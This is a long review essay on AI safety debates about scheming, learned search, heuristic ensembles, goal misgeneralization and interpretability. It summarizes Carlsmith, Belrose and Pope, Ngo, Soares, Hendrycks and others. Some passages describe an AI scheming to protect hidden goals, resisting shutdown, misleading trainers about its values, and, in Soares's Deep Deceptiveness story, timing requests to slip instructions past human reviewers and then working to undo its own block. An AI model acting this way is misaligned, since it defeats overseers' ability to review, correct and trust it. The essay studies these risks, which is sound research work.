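Safety researchers say a model is *scheming* when it behaves well under observation to serve a hidden goal. The hope that heuristic networks will not scheme rests on two premises. The first is that scheming requires an objective that lasts beyond the current task and that deception would help protect. The second is that a heuristic ensemble has no such unified objective, only many rules that apply in different circumstances. If both are true, the ensemble would not scheme, but it could still give false answers, for instance because one of its heuristics favors whatever a user wants to hear.

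Shard theory supports the second premise with an account of how values form. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it to explain human values, and *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes the basic idea. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar contexts. A person's values are the collection of these shards. If a similar process shapes neural networks, the maze network might have a shard that draws it toward any green thing in view, without a standing plan to collect green things.

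Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply this outlook to scheming. They were responding to an argument in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) about the number of goals that could lead a model to scheme. To do well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, but almost any long-term goal could lead a schemer to do equally well, because good behavior would help it gain power later. Since so many more goals lead to scheming, training seems likely to produce one of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

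Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. They cite a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers on other pairs. Networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen, so training evidently doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the data.

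The counting argument might still work for goals if they were separate components. Carlsmith describes a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine", roughly the structure Wentworth hopes to use for retargeting. In a schemer built this way, one hidden goal could replace another without changing how the schemer behaves during training.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces goal slots. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep a great deal of information that is useless for its current one and give up specialized shortcuts like Stockfish's. They expect networks to learn heuristics that depend on context. They still call some AI systems goal-directed, but they treat a goal as a description that people apply to the behavior those heuristics produce. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

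One of their supporting points is that an agent's goal cannot change without changing its behavior in some possible situation. This proves less than it may seem to, because a schemer also meets this condition. It would behave differently once it could get away with it, and training would reveal the difference only if it included such a situation. Explicit goals also seem to explain at least some behavior. People buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and an AI agent that planned its actions in the same way would literally have a goal.

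Belrose and Pope also argue that a network with an explicit inner objective may not pursue it coherently. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system compares a huge number of plans, it will pick one that fools the classifier, such as a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It will not pick a plan to blackmail the administrator into canceling all surgery, because blackmail did not distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones in the classifier's training data.

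This is a good reason to doubt that search is enough for a coherent objective. It is less relevant to capable agents, because the classifier in the example judges plans by their features and does not predict what would happen if the hospital followed them. The search that worries Hubinger and colleagues would predict each plan's consequences.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith (2023) shares some of these doubts about goal slots. *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of the report on scheming, calls a system's goal-directedness clean if its goal is separate from the abilities it uses to pursue the goal, and messy if the goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. Humans are probably somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, but they also grab a cookie on impulse as they walk past the jar.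 Rules of thumb are fast, so a bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts could fail in the cryptocurrency market.

It may be harder for training to produce a schemer if the model's goals are messy. A small change to the weights could not redirect all of the model's abilities toward a new goal. Training would also have to change many of its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention.

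A messy schemer might also do its work worse. Carlsmith illustrates this with two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work itself. Bob would probably push the animals into their cages less forcefully, and horror would distract him, so Fred would do the job better. If training rewards performance, it may likewise select a model that does the task for its own sake over one that does it as a means to something else.

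Scheming may also require more explicit planning than the training tasks do. A chatbot can earn much of its reward through habits of being helpful and honest. A schemer would have to base those habits on a calculation that good behavior leads to power, and be ready to drop them if the calculation changed. AlphaStar adapts its play to win at StarCraft, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power.

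Carlsmith thinks messy systems may still be dangerous. Humans are messy and still seek power, and some people manage to work as spies in governments they despise. The demand for AI systems that can cope with new obstacles should also push developers toward systems that reason explicitly about means and ends.

The report on scheming puts the probability that ordinary training would produce a schemer at about 25 percent, which Carlsmith later lowered to perhaps 20 percent. That estimate assumes that the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 percent does not assume this, so part of the gap comes from disagreement about whether future models will have the kind of goals that scheming requires. Turner sided with Belrose and Pope in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), calling the arguments for deceptive alignment "flimsy".

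### Whether scattered values stay scattered

A network that starts out with many separate values may later unify them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For instance, someone who objects to several ways people harm nature may come to identify as an environmentalist. Ngo summarizes this as "grokking values", after the kind of delayed shift that the modular-addition network went through.

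Ngo expects advanced AI systems to learn a mixture of values early in training, including obedience, honesty, curiosity and perhaps a tendency to stockpile resources. Such a system would mostly behave acceptably, because seizing power would conflict with many of these values. But curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling might merge into a general value of gaining power over the world. The system's outward behavior might not change, because it would still be helpful as a means to power.

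The merger could also happen after training, when an unfamiliar situation first brings the values into conflict. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning. In that case, an audit before deployment would find no hidden goal, because none would exist yet.

This argument challenges the comforting inference more directly than the grid example, because Ngo accepts that a model's values start out scattered. But Ngo also describes pressures in the other direction. Training changes weights gradually, which helps preserve existing values, and AI systems may have less drive than people to make their values consistent. Even people rarely try to unify their tastes in food, and when two values conflict, they often follow whichever feels stronger at the time.

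Values can also become narrower. If a model that values resources in general trains further in settings where money is the only resource, it may come to value only money. Ngo suggests that training could discard a hidden goal in the same way, because a goal that rarely affects behavior adds complexity for little benefit. Hubinger and colleagues instead expect a hidden objective to survive, because training has little effect on an objective that doesn't influence behavior. Both arguments are speculative. In 2023, Ngo knew of no AI system that had reorganized even its beliefs in such a high-level way, and most of the examples of merging values came from human life.

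A model might also unify its values by reflecting on them. Suppose an agent has one shard that makes it care for dogs and another that makes it collect diamonds. If thoughts about dogs keep interrupting its work, it may end up with fewer diamonds and less to spend on dogs. A common decision procedure would then serve both shards better. Defenders of shard theory accept this, but they expect the agent to choose a procedure that preserves what it already values. Critics reply that the agent could choose badly, or could choose a procedure that suits it but harms people.

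Turner thinks an agent is unlikely to end up with a single simple goal. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he calls it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on maximizing one quantity such as diamonds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is not reassured by this. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), he contrasts a mind that cleanly pursues a particular objective with "a pile of kludges" that reflection and chance could send in any direction. Scattered values make a model harder to aim at any goal, good or bad.

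A model also doesn't need a fully unified goal to have something to protect. It might pick up from human writing a strong aversion to having its values changed, which could lead it to mislead its trainers to protect one particular value, even if its other values remained unconnected.

### The argument after AI agents

Several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 would make learned search more likely now apply to language models. The models train on very varied tasks and on text that people wrote, and they can write down intermediate results and return to them. Developers also train them to carry out long tasks on their own, and Carlsmith's estimate for scheming was for models trained on long and varied tasks. These conditions make search more likely than it was in 2019, although some of it may take place in the model's written reasoning instead of inside the network.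 They don't establish that all of a model's searches serve one lasting objective.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that current models look quite different from the agents in the older arguments. He questions the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's research shows that models are psychologically much more complex and inherit many humanlike motivations, or "personas". He is still concerned about powerful AI, and the essay is largely about its risks.

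Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a strawman, but a commenter in the discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) rejected that charge. Amodei's criticism counts against the simplest account, in which training gives a model one narrow goal that drives everything it does. The criticism is weaker against Ngo, who also starts from a model with many motivations and asks what happens to them later.

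The argument from numbers also has defenders. One reader, who returned to Belrose and Pope's essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, agreed that most possible networks cannot carry out long-term deception and that even GPT-5 was limited in this respect. But the reader argued that anyone asking what a very powerful AI would do already assumes that training has produced a capable planner, so the rarity of such planners among all possible networks is no longer reassuring. The reader conceded that the argument carries almost no weight if there are other reasons to rule out strategic scheming.

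Researchers cannot yet settle the dispute by measuring how goal-directed a model is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies problems with methods that study behavior and with methods that look inside the network. One behavioral measure gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. To detect goal-directedness inside the network, one group trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback. Such a classifier could distinguish the two kinds of training without detecting a goal, since the kind of feedback may also affect the activations in other ways.

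## The view that heuristic ensembles can be dangerous and are harder to check

Some researchers argue that a model could be dangerous or hard to check even if an audit found only heuristics inside it, a result that those who fear learned search would count as good news. Their arguments are that simple rules can steer a system competently toward the wrong thing, that a large set of rules may have no explanation short enough for people to check, and that skills that are each harmless can combine to produce deception. Different people make these arguments, and any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

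### A lander that follows the color red

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made the case for harm without search in 2020, using an imaginary version of Lunar Lander. In this simple video game, which researchers often use to train AI agents, the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down gently on a landing pad. Barnett supposes that a landing pad is any patch of ground between two flags, but that every pad in training also happens to be red. An agent could then do well with three rules:

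- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right one at 50 percent.
- If the red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50 percent and the right one at 45 percent.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both thrusters at 35 percent.

The agent checks the screen, applies the rule that fits, and checks again. It never generates or scores possible flight paths, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. But if the real pad is blue and a red crater is nearby, it will make a controlled landing in the crater instead.

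Barnett points out that more knowledge would not necessarily correct this. The lander locates the red ground accurately, but it has no rule about flags. Barnett used the term "malign generalization" for cases where a system behaves so badly in a new setting that people would rather it had failed completely. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is now usually called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in trained game-playing agents.

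Barnett argues that an outer loop as simple as the toy spacecraft's three rules could cause a disaster if the actions it triggered were far more powerful. One rule might call a routine that proves theorems, and another might call a routine that computes the fastest route to Paris. Finding the route would involve search, and the search could work as intended even when a rule called it in the wrong situation. An auditor who examined only the route finder would miss the fault, because it would be in the rule.

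One commenter asked why humans evolved the ability to search over actions if bundles of heuristics work just as well. This is a good objection to the idea that agents without search could match those with it. The commenter withdrew the objection after realizing that Barnett allowed search inside the routines. Barnett claims only that a capable agent may contain search and still go wrong because of something else.

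### Whether a list of rules is easy to read

Hubinger thought the lander fitted the existing theory. An agent that switches between cases has an objective that varies by case, and Hubinger considered such objectives natural. An auditor could read them fairly easily, because a fixed list of conditions is simple compared with the machinery that pursues each aim. Hubinger also expected that an agent would need search to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, but was "pretty uncertain" about that.

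Barnett replied with the example of a person who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in the rest only repeats the instructions. Similarly, saying that a calculator maximizes the probability of showing whatever its program makes it show explains nothing about how calculators work.

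Barnett thinks the choice of description matters because it affects which auditing tools researchers build. A tool that looks for an objective and the search that serves it would fail on the lander. It would be even less useful for an agent whose conditions are nested and repeated in loops.

Hubinger's answer works well for the lander because only one of its rules applies at any moment, so an auditor has just three cases to check. Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models are active at once, and the answer depends on their combined effect. Twenty rules that can each be on or off allow 1,048,576 combinations. If their effects simply add up, an auditor can still study each rule separately, since it contributes the same amount whichever others are active. But a network passes the total through further layers, where one rule's effect may depend on the others.

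Hubinger did name one kind of agent that would be much harder to interpret, in which the objective and the search influence each other. Suppose a coding assistant aims to fix bugs, but switches to making the error message disappear whenever its planner rates a proper fix as too difficult. An auditor could easily list both aims, but would have to predict the planner's rating to know which one the assistant will pursue on a particular bug. In a more complicated agent, the new aim could change the planner's later ratings, which could change the aim again, and so on through many layers. Hubinger noted that humans seem to work somewhat like this, so AI systems might too. Even in this case, Hubinger expected the agent's robust abilities to come from search.

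A participant in an earlier discussion of Barnett's ideas argued that a system can be dangerous even if it searches only occasionally, and gave the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol reads and sees her friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning his escape. Bob's personality is closer to Carol's, but the prison needs to guard him as it would guard Alice. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time, Carol has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past them all. Alice and Bob would look for a situation in which all five fail together.

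Shah agreed that a system like Bob would be risky, but did not expect a tool that looks for the objective in a network's weights to work on it, because most of what Bob does has nothing to do with a single objective.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

The lander's rules at least fit in a short list, but Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large models probably have no such explanation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The essay groups neural networks with the weather, living things and human minds as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't make forecasts by tracking every molecule in the air. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it, because many small influences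 affected the choice.

The central argument compares the size of a model with the length of an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. If so short a text could capture what the model does, engineers should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same. Vendrov used similar reasoning to doubt that large models contain compact programs.

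A short explanation of a model has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the risky ones. For example, "the car brakes for pedestrians" might describe a driving system correctly on almost every street, but an auditor would still want to know what the car does when someone crosses the road carrying a mattress.

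Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until the researchers tried a different dataset, where it responded to another kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task, but the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

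The essay supports some study of a model's internals. It recommends starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthening or weakening them directly. Researchers can do this without tracing how each neuron contributes.

The argument about length is a strong reason to doubt that we can explain a whole model, but an auditor may need to explain only one behavior. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 takes about a paragraph and doesn't explain how the model writes French. Lindsey and colleagues could still use it to change the model's answers by replacing one feature. Partial explanations like this can be useful if they hold in the situations that matter, though those situations are hard to find.

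Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, rejects the idea that complexity rules out explanation in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists haven't given up on explaining living things, which is the harder task. But Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people discovered the problem from its behavior. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internal mechanisms helped explain or fix it.

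The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since given less priority to complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems on which it can measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact.

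These decisions fit the prediction that complete explanations would be hard to obtain, but they don't support the stronger claim, also in Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Lindsey says that Anthropic's safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. People investigating unwanted behavior also want to know why a model acted as it did.

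There is some direct evidence that partial explanations can help an audit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons in open-weight models as safety tools, without extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors developers had added through further training. In that test, the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. An auditor would have no such baseline for a behavior the original model already had.

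Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic still. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, at least 99 percent were. If this also holds for large language models, their heuristics will be much easier to read than Hendrycks and Hiscott expect. But an auditor who understands every neuron would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

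### Deception from ordinary skills

Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that a dangerous behavior can come entirely from such combinations. The essay responds to researchers at large AI laboratories who thought that simply training an AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working. It tells a story about an AI that has had this training and has learned to cut off any reasoning that starts to resemble deception, including reasoning about how human operators review its work. The AI's task is to design experiments for a biology laboratory, and people inspect its longer instructions before anyone carries them out.

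The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks it for possible problems. Its records show that longer instructions cause longer delays. It extrapolates from them and estimates a more than 1 percent chance that this set will block the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually occur because operators take time to inspect long instructions and decide whether to discard them. The AI has no memory of discarded instructions, because its developers left interrupted tasks out of its training to keep it from learning to resist interruption. They did train it to avoid accidents that tie up a lot of resources.

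So the AI looks for a way to prevent the delay. It finds that delays also depend on how new the instructions are and what kinds of questions operators asked that day. The next step would be to consider what the operators are doing, but the learned block stops this line of reasoning. Another process, which monitors the AI's work for problems, detects the interruption and restarts the analysis, which stalls again.

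The monitoring process then translates the problem into an abstract form and tries to solve it there, a technique that has worked on many other problems. It represents the situation as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted connections. Some points stand for operators, and the weights show how carefully each one tends to check the AI's outputs. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests before the long one.

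This plan gets the instructions past the operators without triggering the block, which has never had to work on graphs. Extending the block to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or solve network routing problems. At the end of the story, the AI translates its solution back into the original terms and finds that it already had the knowledge it needed. It then investigates why it could not reach the solution directly, discovers that it cannot reason normally about certain topics, and sets out to fix this.

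No part of this AI exists to deceive. Checking plans, noticing delays, restarting stalled work and looking at a problem from another angle are useful skills, and an AI without them would be far less capable. Soares traces the deception to a fact about the world. Avoiding review really would help the AI complete its task, and an AI that is good at finding helpful facts will tend to find this one. The AI also doesn't need the lasting hidden objective that Hubinger and colleagues require for deceptive alignment, because it aims only to finish a batch of experiments.

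The story assumes that evading review would serve the AI's immediate goals, and that training against deception produces a block on certain topics instead of a general reluctance to mislead people. It also assumes that the AI's problem-solving skills can spread to new settings without the block. Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI systems to reason more strangely. But he argues that any set of skills flexible enough for difficult engineering will have some vulnerability of this kind.

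The AI in the story searches through a graph, so the story is not evidence that heuristics alone could produce such a plan. It is a reason to doubt that an auditor can rule out deception by failing to find a component for it, although only experiments can show where deception is located in real models.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, asked why the AI would get around the block with an elaborate translation into a graph rather than something far more mundane. This is a fair criticism of the plot, though an easier way around the block would hardly be more reassuring. Xu also thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to go further than penalizing deceptive behavior, by training the AI to report its internal reasoning faithfully. Soares expected shallow attempts at this to run into a similar problem, because an AI could understand its own reasoning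 without caring about reporting it.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader thought the AI's learned aversions might grow into a considered desire to avoid deception. Another replied that the AI would first have to reflect on what those aversions were about, which would take it through the stage where the AI in the story discovers the block and starts to work around it.

*Deep Deceptiveness* describes two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not in fact serve, so that it could think freely about whether to deceive its operators and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could ensure that its skills never combine in a way that leads to deception. Soares thinks the second solution would require understanding the AI's reasoning well enough to recognize when safe parts form a dangerous combination. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that mechanistic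 explanations of large models are out of reach, and studying broader patterns of activity cannot replace them, only the first solution is left.

### A grandmaster with one second to move

In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expect a capable model to use a messy stack of heuristics that includes pieces of search. This is a middle position between relying only on simple reflexes and containing a separate search module like the one Wentworth hopes to retarget.

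They compare this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster doesn't have time for a sophisticated search through moves and replies, and has to rely on heuristics. But the grandmaster developed those heuristics over years of play, including many games with enough time to search, so the chosen move may be close to what a search would have found.

Hobbhahn and Peigné expect the same of neural networks mainly because textbook search algorithms repeat one step many times, while a transformer cannot loop within a single pass. To repeat a step, it would need similar copies of that step in several layers, and they think it could usually use that space better. They acknowledge that networks designed to loop might behave differently. A language model can also reason for longer by writing down intermediate steps, much as the grandmaster can with more time.

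One commenter thought the pair underestimated how often transformers learn general procedures. Several papers suggest that a transformer learns from examples in its prompt using something close to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train networks. One of the pair considered this evidence inconclusive. The commenter then pointed to a 12-layer transformer that learned from examples in its prompt about as well as a small network did after 5,000 steps of gradient descent.

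If the middle position is right, the ability to search would grow gradually from one model to the next, so auditors may never get a clear sign that a model has become an optimizer. Hobbhahn and Peigné found this partly encouraging, since researchers would have time to study learned search before it became too powerful. But they became more pessimistic about building a general tool to detect it. The same model might use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, so a tool that recognized one might miss the other. For safety, they care less about whether a model searches at all than about whether it can make long-term plans with catastrophic results.

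Hobbhahn and Peigné also made predictions that experiments could prove wrong. One concerns the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Dynamic programming, a standard method, solves it exactly by building up from the best solutions to smaller versions of the problem. They predicted that a network trained on small knapsack problems would use heuristics instead. A commenter expected the network to learn dynamic programming if it had more layers than the maximum weight. One of the pair replied that finding dynamic programming in a network would change his view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

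## The view that behavior and training matter more than implementation

A fourth group of researchers cares more about what a model does and how developers trained it than about which mechanism it uses. Suppose two networks control identical delivery robots, one with a thousand heuristics and the other with a planner, and both issue the same commands for every possible camera image. If one robot would run over a pedestrian, the other would too in the same circumstances, so the difference in mechanism does not affect the pedestrian's safety.

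On this view, implementation matters in only two ways. Nobody can test every camera image, so knowing the mechanism may help predict what the robots will do on untested ones. The two networks may also stop behaving alike once developers train them further.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks whose outputs match on every input. Each network takes in the position of a pixel and outputs its color, so it can draw only one picture, and that picture is a complete record of its behavior. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures together over many generations. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network in the conventional way to draw the same skull.

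The two networks were very different inside. Changing one particular weight in the bred network smoothly opened the skull's mouth and kept the face coherent. Changes to single weights in the trained network mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues compare networks like the trained one to spaghetti code, in which programmers have pasted the same logic into many places.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether such differences matter under further training. They began with the function |*x*|, which turns both 3 and −3 into 3. They built one network by hand to compute it as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and trained others conventionally on examples. They then trained all the networks on positive numbers only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then restoring it, twenty times. Afterward they tested the networks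 on negative numbers. The hand-built network had forgotten far less than the others if the slope changed in at least five small steps. Small steps did not help the conventionally trained networks.

The skull networks behaved similarly when Lehman and Stanley trained them on one part of the picture to open and close the mouth thirty times. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventional one gradually corrupted it. But both networks forgot a great deal when the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, so the bred network's advantage depended on the change suiting its structure.

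Developers often update a model after testing it, so two models that pass the same tests today using different mechanisms may need different amounts of checking after an update. But developers can repeat the tests, and the mechanism would then matter only for what the repeated tests miss.

### Reading an objective from behavior

Shah, who doubted that engineers could retarget a search, describes the main risk as a system's capabilities carrying over to new situations while its objective does not. This description refers to no mechanism and defines the objective as whatever goal best predicts the system's behavior. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having the beliefs and goals that explain its behavior.

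*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as a model behaving in a way that fits some unintended goal in a new setting, even though it could do the intended task there, perhaps after a little extra training. The model doesn't have to represent the unintended goal internally.

One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow a partner bot that showed it the order. The experimenters then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot skillfully around obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization. That failure was also more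 harmful, since an agent that did nothing would have avoided the penalties.

A second example shows how developers can fix such a failure without examining the network's inner workings. An agent trained to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had encountered stretches without monsters during training, and they went back to collecting apples.

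*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the phrase "best predicts behavior" more exact. For any proposed goal, it models how agents at every level of competence would act, then measures how well the best-fitting model predicts the choices of the agent being studied. A mouse scores high for the goal of getting cheese if it always goes to the cheese, but not if it wanders at random. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores high, because assuming that it acts against the goal predicts its choices equally well.

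*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that such a score isn't an objective measure of goal-directedness, because it only describes how well a formal model fits a system. That may not matter to someone who only wants good predictions, but a bigger problem is that several goals can fit equally well. In training, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" predicted the same moves, and their predictions differed only with the misleading bot. People can use a definition based on behavior to identify what went wrong, but they could not have used it to predict which goal the agent would pursue.

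### Steering without search

The behavioral view also covers systems that "Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves out. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to that work, AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two things people call optimization. A *selection* process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best. A *control* process has only one path through the world and uses feedback to steer along it, so every action matters.

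A thermostat controls a room's temperature without selecting among possible futures. It turns on the heat when it senses that the room is too cold. A guided missile may also keep a simple model of where its target is, but it can calculate its course from a formula. Hubinger and colleagues would not call such a missile an optimizer, since it runs no search, but it is still dangerous. A chess program both controls and selects, because it has one game to win and chooses each move by comparing many.

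Demski thinks a powerful controller could be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan a betrayal. Developers might also fail to prevent such a controller. If they discouraged search by limiting the computation available for it, a missile-like system would be unaffected because it doesn't search.

One of the people behind "Risks from Learned Optimization" replied in the discussion that selectors probably behave more coherently than controllers on very different inputs. A selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this. They agreed that a definition based purely on behavior would be better, because behavior is what causes harm, but the team had not found one.

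Another commenter disputed the assumption that control is cruder than search. To heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, no pattern of switching the heater on and off works better than leaving it on until the water is warm. The commenter argued that people search when they don't yet know what to do. If so, when an auditor finds no search in a model, the model may have already mastered its task.

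Soares makes the behavioral case for worrying about capable systems in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, so a system that is good at them has to keep returning to its target. If people later try to shut it down, it may treat them as another obstacle.

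The argument leaves open what happens inside the system. Like Carlsmith's point about messy humans, it implies that a system good enough at bringing about outcomes can do great harm no matter how untidy its mechanism is.

A later review of the essay pointed out a gap in this reasoning. An AI might pursue a distant goal but also want to act with integrity, and its desire for integrity could win when the two conflict. The AI's pursuit of the goal might also work internally in a way that never makes betrayal look attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Two systems could therefore seem equally determined in tests but behave differently later because their desires are implemented differently.

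### Tracing behavior to the training data

Developers choose the training data, so they could try to control a model's behavior through it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect that learned programs will often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". They ask how patterns in the data produce structure in the network and how that structure determines behavior on new inputs, not whether such ensembles are preferable to general algorithms. Most current safety methods already work by shaping the data, but developers don't understand the steps between the data and the model's behavior. The paper only partly supports the behavioral view, because Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think tests cannot be enough without an understanding of internal structure.

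They use a result from Bayesian statistics to show how training could favor a simple, wrong solution even if the data point to a complicated, right one. Suppose that the simple solution's average error is higher by *d*, and that the accurate solution's complexity is higher by *c*. Complexity here is lower when the weights have more room to vary without making the results worse. With *n* training examples, and ignoring smaller terms, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the simple solution as long as

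*n* / ln *n* < *c* / *d*

If *c* is 10 and *d* is 0.01, the learner prefers the shortcut until it has seen about 9,100 examples. Neural network training is not Bayesian inference, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which networks moved between solutions in a similar way during training.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use this theory to choose which algorithm a network learns. They trained transformers to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each symbol but in the wrong order. A network could therefore score perfectly on the training data either by checking the nesting or by counting the symbols. Among 100 networks trained on the original data, average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 31 percent, and most had learned to count.

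Wang and Murfet measured how individual training examples affected the complexity of each solution, then added more of the examples that seemed to favor one solution. In one data set, they added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. All 100 networks trained on it learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4 percent on the omitted sequences. Another set of additions raised the average to 49.7 percent. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so the correct answers did not show which rule to use. Wang and Murfet had meant the second set to make counting more complex, but it mainly made the nesting solution simpler.

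Wang and Murfet did control generalization through data, but they did it by examining trained networks of both kinds. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, forecast behavior without looking at any weights. In one of their three tasks, a transformer sees colored balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. It can memorize the urns from training and work out which one it is probably seeing, or it can estimate the mix of colors from the draws alone, which also works for new urns.

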